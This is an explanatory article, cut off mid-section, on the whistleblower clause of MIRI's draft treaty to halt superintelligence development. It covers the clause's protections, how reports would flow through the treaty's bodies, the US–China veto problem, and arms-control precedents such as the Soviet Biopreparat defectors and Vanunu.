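# Insider whistleblowing as verification in MIRI's draft agreement on superintelligence

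## What is the draft agreement, and why does it need insiders?

The whistleblower clause is one paragraph of a proposed treaty that would stop the development of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The clause promises protection and asylum to people who report violations by a government, a company or anyone else. The drafters call such people "a key source of information", the same phrase they use for states' own monitoring. Each member state would want proof that its rivals had stopped, and satellites and inspectors could supply only part of it. If a government hid a few hundred chips on a military base, or set a small team to work on better training methods, there might be little for an outsider to see, but the people who worked there would know about it.

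### Origin and status

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, wrote the draft agreement and announced it on 18 November 2025. MIRI has warned for more than two decades that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning behind them and the older treaties they borrow from.

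An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared in September 2025 on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present techniques would kill everyone. It acknowledges that its drafters were neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The September draft has the same limits on training as the November text, but it gives power to a council of 15 states that would approve inspections by majority vote. The November text starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which must agree.

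No state has adopted the draft agreement. Scher and colleagues present it as an illustration, describe many of its numbers as best guesses, and expect that real negotiators would rewrite it and probably divide it among several treaties. They also write that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, a sentence they kept in the version published in conference proceedings in July 2026 (Scher and colleagues 2026). In its *Summary* of the agreement, MIRI replies that many policies lack political will until it suddenly appears, and that a near miss or a surge of public support could change matters quickly. In late 2026 MIRI pointed to calls from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible industry slowdown, though a slowdown would be a much smaller step than a treaty that could last for decades.

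### The rules and the bodies that run them

The central rule limits the size of training runs, the computations that produce an AI model. The agreement measures size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run uses. Under Article IV, states that join (the Parties) ban any run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. The upper limit is strict by 2025 standards, because the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model. MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do, but chose FLOP because inspectors can count it, while nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training.

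Counting operations requires knowing where the chips are, so Article V obliges Parties to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored facilities. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The threshold follows from the training limits. MIRI assumes that one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster just under the threshold could therefore run small experiments freely but would take a very long time to break the ban. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cheat could have evaded this rule by linking many small clusters over the internet. In April 2026 the team therefore extended the rule to also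 cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

Limits on chips would weaken if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 27 in three years, and a job that once needed 16 chips would fit on one. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal if it does not advance general abilities towards ASI.

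Under a definition in Article II, parties must assume that any unauthorised AI development beyond the Article IV limits aims at ASI. This makes informants' task easier, because if they can show that a project crossed a limit, they do not have to prove what its leaders meant to build.

Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sets policy and approves inspections by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), a permanent staff under a Director-General, coordinates monitoring, keeps the chip registers and receives reports of violations. Either Council member can veto the CTB's decisions.

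### What outside monitoring would miss

Large data centres are hard to hide. One H100 draws about 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much electricity as a small city. Sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually have substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. Their transmission lines show up even in public satellite images. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and be visible from above.

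Scher and colleagues expect smaller clusters to be harder to find. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably also fairly easy, but they call the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Yet by their own figures, a cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days, and a cluster of 100 could do it in about four months. A state could therefore break the central rule with equipment that satellites might well miss. The search would also take time. Article V gives Parties 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the more detailed timetable in Appendix D allows until the second year for clusters of between 16 and 100.

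Research is harder still to observe. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) draws on a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The developers of about half of those innovations used less than 8 H100-equivalents, and the draft agreement lets anyone own 16 without declaring them. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to know which will survive need more chips and become easier to notice, but their early work would still escape notice. In an August 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) named verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points.

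Spying could close some of the gap. The draft agreement leaves it to the Parties and gives the CTB no intelligence service of its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason for such a division: states have spent decades building up their intelligence capabilities, and an international agency with permission to spy would expose them to new risks. It adds that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies. But national agencies can miss violations too. For example, Scher and colleagues note that they may be unable to gather intelligence on work inside a rival's military facilities.

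This is where they expect insiders to help. Their notes to Article X list the violations that a whistleblower could report:

- Under Article IV, training runs that escape monitoring, exceed the limits or use prohibited distributed methods.
- Under Article V, undeclared clusters, hardware that a Party has failed to consolidate, and chips that someone has diverted to secret sites.
- Under Article VI, which puts chip production under monitoring, new chips that leave the factory untracked or lack required security features.
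- Under Article VIII, prohibited research.

Most of these violations leave some physical trace, however small. Prohibited research may leave little beyond files and the researchers' memories, so the other verification methods are least able to replace insiders in detecting it.

### How the authors rate whistleblowers

Appendix D of the draft agreement contains two tables that rate eleven ways of finding AI chips. One table is for a state searching its own territory, and the other is for outsiders checking that state's work. For each cluster size, the tables mark a method "very useful" or "somewhat useful, but can't be relied on", or leave it blank. The selection below compares whistleblower programmes with some of the alternatives.

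| Method and purpose | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes, international check | very | very | very | very | very |
| Whistleblower programmes, search at home | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Satellites and aircraft, international check | very | very | somewhat | blank | blank |
| Power monitoring, international check | very | very | blank | blank | blank |
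| Inspections, international check | very | very | very | very | somewhat |
| Human intelligence and interviews, international check | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |

Mandatory reporting by owners and the tracking of chip sales are the only other methods that get the top mark for international checks at all five sizes. Both depend on records. A state with a secret cluster would leave it out of its declarations, but the authors think that even classified programmes probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. No method gets any mark for a single chip.

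According to Scher and colleagues, whistleblowers give foreign inspectors information that they could not otherwise reach. A domestic government can also order owners to report their chips, go through sales records, question technicians and send in the police. This difference explains the gap between the two whistleblower rows. The ratings for human intelligence and interviews fit this reading, since they are higher for domestic governments than for foreign inspectors. Interviews are "very useful" at home for all but the smallest clusters, but only "somewhat useful" to outsiders, who could run only a limited programme of them.

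These marks are judgements, made without measuring how often insiders report hidden equipment. The scale is also coarse. A hall of 100,000 chips gets the same mark as a rack of 16, though it needs far more staff and so has many more potential informants. The tables rate only the detection of chips, not of banned research.

Scher's 2026 paper fills part of the gap on research. It lists 28 ways to verify a research ban and puts whistleblowers first among the eight that target covert projects. The order reflects what Scher describes as an informal assessment of costs and benefits, so it is another judgement from one of the same authors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Scher and Thiergart, gives a third favourable rating. It rates the feasibility of whistleblower programmes as "high" and estimates that one could be set up in less than a year. That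 rating does not cover how much a programme would find.

Baker and colleagues, who work independently of MIRI, also include whistleblowers among their methods of verification through people. They point out that insiders can speak up without a formal programme, but that the things that encourage them to do so, such as regular in-person contact, are harder to arrange without one. This is a reason for a treaty to mention whistleblowers.

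### The authors' case for using insiders

Scher and colleagues make two main arguments for the clause. The first is that people inside a secret project may have their own reasons to report it. Someone who helps with a hidden training run may also fear what it could produce, because if ASI threatens everyone, it threatens that person and their family too. Silence is still safer for an employee who could lose a job or go to prison for talking. The clause aims to reduce those risks so that people who are already worried have less reason to stay quiet.

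According to Appendix D, states would probably sign an agreement this demanding only if concern about AI had already become widespread, so some of the people on any secret project would share that concern. National leaders could encourage them to report hidden chips by presenting this as a patriotic or humanitarian duty. The appendix also predicts that even a carefully compartmentalised state project would need many staff, and that choosing them for their discretion would not remove the risk of disclosure.

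Their second argument is that the prospect of whistleblowing deters cheating. A government that considers cheating has to treat each person it recruits as a possible source for its rivals. If caught, it could face sanctions, the loss of its AI hardware or, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. The more likely it thinks a report is, the less attractive a secret project becomes. This could work even if nobody ever filed a report, as long as the leaders who would have to approve the project expected somebody to.

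## What does the clause promise, and what happens to a report?

Paragraph 2 of Article X defines who counts as a whistleblower, forbids retaliation against them, gives them ways to report and offers them asylum. Most of its provisions impose duties on governments, including any government that a whistleblower might accuse. How well these provisions work therefore depends on other parts of the draft agreement, which set out who sees a report, who can order an inspection and who rules on mistreatment.

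### Who qualifies, and for reporting what

A Covered Whistleblower is a person who, in good faith, gives the coalition or a Party credible information about a violation. Scher and colleagues list employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with material information, so a driver who delivered servers could qualify as well as an engineer. The definition also covers "Associated Persons", who are family members and close associates who helped with the disclosure or are at risk because of it.

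The clause covers attempted and planned violations as well as completed ones. Its examples largely match the violations listed in the notes to Article X, with false declarations added. It also covers "other activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction", so an engineer in a state outside the agreement could qualify by reporting a dangerous project, even though that state is not bound by the agreement's rules. The engineer's government would have no duty to refrain from punishment, however, so asylum would be the main help on offer.

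The tests of good faith and credibility are less clear. Article II defines twenty terms but neither of these, and no article names a body to apply them. On an ordinary reading, good faith concerns the person's honesty and credibility concerns the quality of the information. A technician who honestly mistook a normal server room for a secret AI cluster might then pass the first test but fail the second, and would find out only after reporting. The draft also requires "credible information" for a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, and "credible evidence" for military action under Article XII. Negotiators would probably want a lower standard for protecting a whistleblower than for military action.

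The definition mentions disclosures to the coalition or a Party, so someone who went to a newspaper instead might not qualify.

### Protection from retaliation

Parties must prohibit and prevent retaliation by anyone, whether an employer or a state. Forbidden measures include dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, visa cancellation, imprisonment, physical violence and "other adverse measures". Contract terms that would limit a protected disclosure, such as non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements, are void.

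State secrecy laws are a bigger obstacle than contracts for people on government projects. The clause does not name these laws, but it forbids civil or criminal actions in retaliation. A Party that prosecuted an official for revealing a hidden cluster would therefore break the agreement, even if its own law made the disclosure a crime.

The outcome is less certain for informants who took part in the violation, and they are likely to know the most about it. Article IX requires Parties to punish researchers who do restricted work, while Article X bars only punishment for reporting. Neither article grants immunity to researchers who reveal their own banned work when they report it, so a prosecutor could claim to be punishing the research rather than the report.

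### Channels, identity and asylum

The CTB must run secure, confidential reporting channels that people can use anonymously. Each Party must also set up domestic channels that are "interoperable" with the CTB's. Scher and colleagues do not explain the word, but it presumably means that a report made through a domestic channel could reach the international staff. Without that link, a domestic channel would be of little use to anyone who wanted to report the government running it.

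Article IX would give researchers another chance to talk, since it allows American and Chinese officials to interview them about their work. However, their home state may oversee those interviews. A researcher could hardly report a secret with an official of their own government in the room, so the confidential channels would still be necessary.

The CTB and the Parties may reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary and with protective measures in place. Unauthorised disclosure and mistreatment of a whistleblower both count as violations of the agreement. Under Article XI, both go to the Executive Council, which can respond as it would to a hidden data centre.

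Parties offer asylum or humanitarian protection to people who have to leave, provide safe-conduct travel documents and coordinate secure transit. The offer includes families, and it appears to include close associates at risk, because the definition of Covered Whistleblowers includes Associated Persons. No rule specifies which Party should take them in. The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people with a well-founded fear of persecution, but Scher and colleagues say states might have to amend or supplement it so that AI whistleblowing clearly qualifies. Travel documents would help only those who could reach a border. The ban on retaliation forbids a Party to restrict a whistleblower's movement, but a government that had hidden a cluster might well ignore that rule too.

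### Does the clause offer a reward?

The clause mentions "incentives", but none of its four subparagraphs sets a payment for whistleblowers, creates a fund or obliges anyone to pay. The only material benefits they describe are protection, asylum and help with travel. Article V applies the "protections and incentives" of Article X to the process of moving chips into monitored sites.

In their notes on Article IX, Scher and colleagues write that states could offer whistleblowers "asylum and financial incentives", and refer the reader to Article X. In their notes on Article X, they treat payment as a possible change to the clause. It could encourage more people to report, but it "may be seen as paying citizens to defect on their own countries". These passages leave payment to each state, so a Party could offer a reward without breaking the agreement, but a whistleblower could not demand one.

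Appendix D suggests compensating owners who hand over their chips, and the notes to Articles VIII and IX cite programmes that paid weapons scientists to do approved work. Neither payment is a reward for information, though both are easy to confuse with one.

### A report about a smaller Party

Suppose a technician in a small member state finds 400 H100-equivalents in a warehouse and suspects that nobody has declared them. By the drafters' figures, a cluster of that size could reach the banned 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. The technician anonymously sends photographs and an address to the CTB.

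The report goes to the CTB's Information Consolidation division, which also receives intelligence from the Parties. Its staff could check the address against the register of clusters that each Party must update every 90 days, and compare the photographs with chip sales records or satellite images. If the warehouse is missing from the register, the state has broken Article V, whatever the chips are used for.

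The division's analysis then goes to the Executive Council. A Party can also ask the Council for an inspection directly. The Council may seek more information, propose a challenge inspection or decide to do nothing. The accused state has no vote on an inspection, but because the Council decides by consensus, a single ally on it could veto the inspection.

If the Council approves, the state must open the site within 24 hours. During that time, other Parties may watch the warehouse, and their officials may inspect people and vehicles leaving it. This precaution is important because 400 chips would fit in 50 ordinary eight-chip servers, which a few trucks could carry away.

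Both the inspected Party and the Party that requested the inspection must approve the inspectors. The CTB keeps lists of acceptable inspectors, which should make it harder for a state to stall by rejecting every name. This leaves a small gap when the Council acts on the CTB's own analysis, because no Party has made a request and the text does not provide for anyone else to give the second approval. Inspectors may pass on to the Council only what is relevant to the agreement.

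The draft agreement allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each Party's territory, unless the Council changes the limit by consensus. The limit is the same for a small state as for one the size of China, which would have far more places to hide a cluster.

Once inspectors find the chips, the Council can rule that the state has violated the agreement. Under Article XI it may then require extra monitoring, order the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions are the measures in Article XII to stop ASI development, by force if necessary. They include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes.

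The text gives the CTB no deadline for analysing a report and the Council none for acting on it. When one Party raises a concern with another under Article XI, the accused Party must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. But this route warns the accused before anyone is watching the suspected site. A Party with a whistleblower's tip would do better to go straight to the Council, as Article X allows.

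### The same report about the United States or China

If the warehouse is instead in the United States or China, the same rules apply, but the accused state sits on the Council. The provisions, read together, have several problems that Scher and colleagues do not raise in their notes to Article X.

The most obvious problem is that an accused member can block the inspection. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions and makes no exception for a member with a stake in the outcome. The same rule would apply to a finding that a violation took place. MIRI describes the Council as a possible neutral arbitrator in disputes, which is plausible when the accused is a third state, but either of the Council's two members, if accused, could veto both the search for evidence and any ruling on it.

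Secrecy is also weaker than the whistleblower clause suggests. Paragraph 4 of Article X obliges the CTB to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including reports, and adds that it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. So if a Chinese technician told the CTB about a Chinese cluster, the CTB would have to send the report to Beijing, just as it would have to send an American technician's report to Washington.

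The two paragraphs can be read as consistent. Paragraph 2 allows the CTB to reveal an identity only when strictly necessary, and a name might not be "relevant to compliance", the phrase that ends the list in paragraph 4. On this reading, the CTB could remove the name and forward the rest. But nothing in the text gives the narrower rule priority, and "all information" is a broad phrase. Even with the name removed, photographs of the warehouse's interior could be enough for investigators to find the source if only a dozen people have ever entered it.

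Anonymous reporting protects whistleblowers better, because the CTB cannot pass on a name it never had. But someone who wants asylum must eventually reveal who they are, and the CTB may find it harder to judge the good faith of a source it cannot identify.

In their commentary on Article X, Scher and colleagues cite the "third party rule", under which an intelligence service that receives secret information may not share it further without permission from the service that supplied it. Applying such a rule to whistleblowers is a possible remedy, since it would let the source or the Party that first received the report decide who else could see it, but paragraph 4 as written would not permit that.

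The third problem arises if the technician's government finds out and retaliates. Imprisoning a whistleblower is a violation, but the same Council rules on violations. A member that had jailed its own citizen could therefore veto a finding that it had committed a violation, or a finding that its officials had leaked the person's name.

### Ways around the Council

The best reply from the text is that whistleblowers don't have to report to the CTB. The clause protects people who report to "the coalition or a Party", so a Chinese technician could go directly to American officials, or an American to Chinese officials. The duty to share everything applies only to the CTB, so a Party that received a report could keep the source's name secret, arrange asylum and decide how much to reveal.

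An investigation could continue even if the accused state used its veto. Under Paragraph 4, the United States and China each run an independent verification effort with their own intelligence services, which could use the tip to direct satellites, intercept communications or look for other sources. Either country could raise the matter formally under Article XI without a Council vote. Refusing an inspection would itself be a reason for suspicion, especially if the accused state could not convincingly explain what was in the warehouse.

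Article XII also lets a Party take Protective Action without the Council's permission if it has credible evidence that a state is developing ASI or about to start. Except in emergencies, the Party must try measures such as sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council before using force. The Council reviews the action after it has started, and since the Council works by consensus, a member that had acted could block a ruling against itself.

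These provisions make the design more workable than the voting rule alone would suggest. Each power would watch the other mainly through its own sources, with the CTB as a supplement. But it would have to rely more on the whistleblower's information than in the case of the smaller state, where inspectors could enter the warehouse and settle the question. If China or the United States refused inspectors entry, the other power would have to decide from the evidence it already had whether to impose sanctions or take stronger action against a nuclear-armed state.

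Acting on a report could also endanger the person who made it. A state that takes Protective Actions must publish a statement identifying the activities and assets it is targeting, either at the start or as soon as security permits. Even if the statement did not mention a whistleblower, the accused government could use it to work out who had known about those activities and assets.

### What changed between the two drafts

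MIRI's earlier *If Anyone Builds It* draft, from September 2025, proposed a different way of handling reports. Its Article X has almost the same whistleblower paragraph, with the same definition, ban on retaliation, anonymous channels and offer of asylum, and it also mentions incentives without setting a payment. The main differences are in the surrounding institutions.

| | September 2025 draft | November 2025 draft agreement |
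|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), or a Party | CTB, or a Party |
| Executive Council | 15 states | United States and China at first |
| Approval of an inspection | Majority of the Council | Consensus |
| Who inspects | ISIA officials | Inspectors from agreed lists |
| Ruling on retaliation | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Duty to give the United States and China all information | None | Yes |

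Under the September rules, eight votes out of 15 would approve an inspection. The United States or China could vote against an inspection of its own territory, but could stop it only if at least seven other members also withheld their support. The ISIA would also have no standing duty to forward a whistleblower's report to either power. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website was generally more protective of information. The agency would keep the details of declared training runs to itself unless it found a violation, in which case it would inform all Parties.

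As written, the September draft offers more to someone who wants to report one of the two leading AI powers through an international body. Its weakness is that both powers would have to accept inspections ordered by other states.

Scher and colleagues explain the later arrangement in their notes to Article III. Parallel verification by the United States, China and possibly other Council members is meant to give each the assurance it needs while preserving as much of its autonomy as possible and not hampering its existing intelligence work. They believe both countries would insist on verification based on their own analysis. They also limit the central body to functions that must be centralized, such as maintaining the rules on AI research.

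This is a good reason for letting each power check the other, but it does not justify requiring the CTB to share whistleblower reports unfiltered. Negotiators could keep the parallel efforts and exempt from sharing anything that might identify a source, which would give both powers slightly less to analyse. The veto is harder to fix. If the accused had to abstain on a two-member Council, its rival could order inspections alone. Adding members under the present rule would create more vetoes. A larger Council with majority voting would solve the problem, but would bring back the loss of control that the November draft is meant to avoid.

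Later publications have not changed these provisions. The July 2026 conference version reprints only the main body of the paper and refers readers to the full document for the articles. In it, Scher and colleagues mention whistleblowers only in passing, as one way to find chips and to check compliance with the research ban. MIRI's May 2026 summary describes the same protections, consensus rule and measures against violators. The full text that includes the April 2026 limit on accelerator memory still has the unfiltered-sharing rule. MIRI listed no replacement for the agreement among its governance team's posts up to September 2026.

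## What do arms-control treaties and past informants show?

Scher and colleagues follow each article of the draft agreement with older treaties and laws that have similar terms. They cite these precedents to show that such terms are feasible, which is easier than showing that the terms worked. For the whistleblower clause and the inspections that could follow a report, they draw mainly on nuclear safeguards, the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1951 Refugee Convention and two American immigration laws. Each supports one part of the design, but none gives insiders a protected right to report their own government to an international body.

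### The precedents in the draft agreement

The reporting channels are modeled on the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the system of declarations and inspections that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Scher and colleagues, safeguards encourage internal reporting and provide channels for it. They concede that neither safeguards nor the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would protect an informant whose government retaliated, so they added protection and asylum to the draft. The IAEA is therefore a precedent for receiving information but not for protecting informants, which is the clause's main promise.

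Individual informants also have no obvious place in the IAEA's routine work. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) sorts the agency's information into three streams: what a state declares about itself, what inspectors collect, and other material from open sources, the agency's databases and states that volunteer information about other states. Krawec does not list insiders as a source, though an insider's report could arrive through a government. Krawec thinks the system works because analysts compare the streams.

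Good information does not guarantee access. Intelligence from member states led the IAEA to demand a special inspection in North Korea in 1993. Scher and colleagues cite this as a benefit of sharing intelligence, but North Korea refused the inspection and then announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Challenge inspections come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member state request an inspection of any site in another. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trains inspectors for them, and 13 inspectors rehearsed in Slovakia with live chemical agents in May 2025. But no state had requested one by July 2025, 28 years after the convention took effect, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). States have instead asked for other kinds of mission, in places including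 Syria, Ukraine and Britain. In *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Greengarden (2020) examined the option of making the first request after the April 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people, and called such a request uncharted territory.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that 193 states will accept short-notice inspections on paper, but it offers no example of an informant's report leading to one. Inspections are also easier to block under the draft agreement. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's members vote against it within 12 hours, whereas the draft requires every member of its own Council to agree. The draft is more helpful to informants in how an inspection can be proposed. The OPCW (2025) said in an October statement that its staff cannot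 start any investigation and that only states can act. Under the draft, a possible inspection can reach the Council through the CTB's analysis, without a state's request.

Existing asylum law would not protect every whistleblower. The 1951 Refugee Convention covers people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. Someone who had revealed a hidden data centre could argue that their government saw this as a political act, but the argument might fail under the present wording. The Convention also defines a refugee as someone already outside their own country, so it would not help a technician who could not leave.

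Section 7 of the CIA Act of 1949 lets the United States admit up to a hundred defectors and family members a year when this serves national security or intelligence. The Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other advanced technology. These laws are good evidence that a government will admit foreigners whose knowledge it wants. Neither gives an informant a right to enter, and the 1992 act did not require scientists to report anything. The draft agreement would go further by requiring a Party to offer protection even if it gained nothing from the informant.

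### Earlier plans for citizen reporting

Proposals to have citizens help verify disarmament are closer precedents, though Scher and colleagues do not cite them. The physicist Leo Szilard raised the idea in 1946, according to *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), a report on a workshop at Princeton University. Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, describes several later versions. In 1961 Szilard suggested giving informants a tax-free reward of one million dollars, which the accused government would pay and could recover if the information proved false. The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn proposed revising the UN Charter to require anyone who knew of a violation to report it. Their plan included rewards, asylum for informants' families and a ban on punishing informants.

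Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb and later campaigned against it, revived these ideas after the Cold War. He thought technical monitoring could verify deep cuts in nuclear arsenals but not their elimination, because a state that kept even a few weapons could blackmail the others. He therefore argued that national laws should make reporting violations a right and a duty. He expected this to work especially well for nuclear weapons, since making or hiding them takes many specialists and complex facilities. That reasoning applies better to large data centres than to banned AI research, which may need only a few people.

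As evidence that people would report violations, Rotblat cited a 1958 opinion poll in six democracies. At least half of the respondents in every country said they would report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons. Overall, 84 percent of scientists and engineers said they would, compared with 69 percent of others. These results are encouraging, but respondents risked nothing by telling a pollster they would inform on their government, and scientists and engineers made up only about 1.5 percent of the samples. Rotblat accepted that reporting would be harder under a dictatorship, but argued that a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation.

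He worried more about false reports. A state that planned to cheat could flood the system with them to discredit it, and he feared that cash rewards would encourage false reporting. He suggested ignoring anonymous reports, checking each informant's good faith before acting, and punishing deliberate lies. The draft agreement takes the opposite approach to anonymous reports.

Dieter Deiseroth, a German judge who wrote about whistleblowing, took up societal verification again in 2000. Costa Rica had by then submitted a fuller legal text, the 1997 Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, to the United Nations. The *Letter dated 17 December 2007 from the Permanent Representatives of Costa Rica and Malaysia* (2007) contains an updated version, which deals with several matters that MIRI's draft agreement leaves open.

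| | Model Nuclear Weapons Convention, 2007 | Draft agreement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | A duty for everyone | Protected, but voluntary |
| National secrecy laws | The duty to report overrides them | Not named, though Parties may not retaliate |
| Informants who took part | May escape punishment if they confess before the agency hears from another source | No immunity |
| Asylum | A right in all other member states if the informant is in danger | Parties offer it, with no rule on which one |
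| Payment | The Executive Council may award it | "Incentives", with no sum or fund |
| Disputes over retaliation | Appeal to the agency against a national decision, with a final ruling | Executive Council, by consensus |

The payment provision is in square brackets, which usually mark wording that negotiators have yet to settle. The bodies responsible for carrying out these promises also differ. The model convention's Executive Council would have 44 members and decide by a two-thirds majority, so an accused nuclear power could not block a decision alone. Its staff would have to report unresolved doubts about compliance to the Council, including doubts that came from confidential sources.

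These rules have never bound a state, because governments never negotiated the model convention into a treaty. A second opportunity came with the talks on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In *Addressing Verification in the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Mian, Patton and Glaser (2017) called for a "Rotblat clause" that would oblige citizens to report prohibited activities and protect those who did. They thought insiders would be especially important for exposing weapons research, the same gap that whistleblowers are meant to fill in the draft agreement. The negotiators did not include the clause, even though they were a fairly sympathetic audience. Their states had chosen to ban nuclear weapons, and none of the nuclear powers took part.

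Meanwhile, the meaning of societal verification has shifted towards outside observers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* is about big data, social media and commercial satellite images. The groups that do this work are mostly in a handful of Western countries, and they can study a building's roof but not what its staff are doing. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, warned that the authorities could mistake citizens who collect such data for spies, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Bansak (2012) found renewed proposals for formal whistleblowing systems but was not fully optimistic about societal verification as a whole.

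No arms-control treaty in force appears to contain a whistleblowing clause like the draft agreement's. The available evidence about insiders comes from people who spoke up without such a clause.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then expanded its biological weapons programme despite the ban. From about 1973, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they did not know how large the programme was.

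Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 during a business trip to France. He described a huge offensive biological weapons programme that included work on plague bacteria resistant to antibiotics. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in January 1991 their experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied the allegations and restricted what they could see, but the visitors left convinced that the work was offensive.

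Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of Pasechnik's account from a more senior position. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. Russia then agreed to further visits, but Western experts never gained access to its military biological laboratories. Neither informant was punished. Pasechnik worked as a scientist in Britain until his death in 2001, and Alibek published a memoir in 1999.

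This is the best historical case for the whistleblower clause, because insiders exposed a large treaty violation that satellites had failed to establish. But the Soviet state kept the program secret for about 15 years before one of Biopreparat's senior scientists defected, even though it employed tens of thousands of people by Alibek's account. Many employees knew only their own part of the work, and cover stories explained the rest. The risk that one of them would talk did not deter Soviet leaders from cheating. The first visits took place 15 months after Pasechnik's defection, and a hidden AI cluster could finish a banned training run in much less time.

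### Vanunu and Israel's nuclear weapons

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona and secretly photographed it. In 1986, after leaving the country, he gave his pictures and story to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear experts check them before reporting that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons. By then the programme was more than 20 years old. American intelligence had concluded years earlier that Israel had probably built nuclear weapons, so Vanunu mainly revealed the programme's scale and details.

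Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and abducted him before the article appeared. An Israeli court sentenced him to 18 years in prison, of which he spent about 11 in solitary confinement. According to Mian and colleagues, he argued at his trial that he had needed to force Israel to acknowledge the programme and open it to inspection so that it could disarm. Israel did neither and still refuses to confirm or deny that it has nuclear weapons. After his release in 2004, the government barred him from leaving the country.

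Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu exposed no violation of it, and no inspectors had a right to follow up his evidence. The draft agreement would provide a procedure for following up such evidence, but it might not have covered Vanunu, because he went to a newspaper. His abduction also shows that a state that takes in a whistleblower may have to guard them against the intelligence service of the state they accused.

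### Iraq from 1995 to 2003

Iraq began making biological weapons in the 1980s and hid the programme from UN inspectors for four years after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors made the first breakthrough without a defector, when they found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. On 1 July 1995, Iraqi officials admitted to producing biological agents but still denied putting them into weapons.

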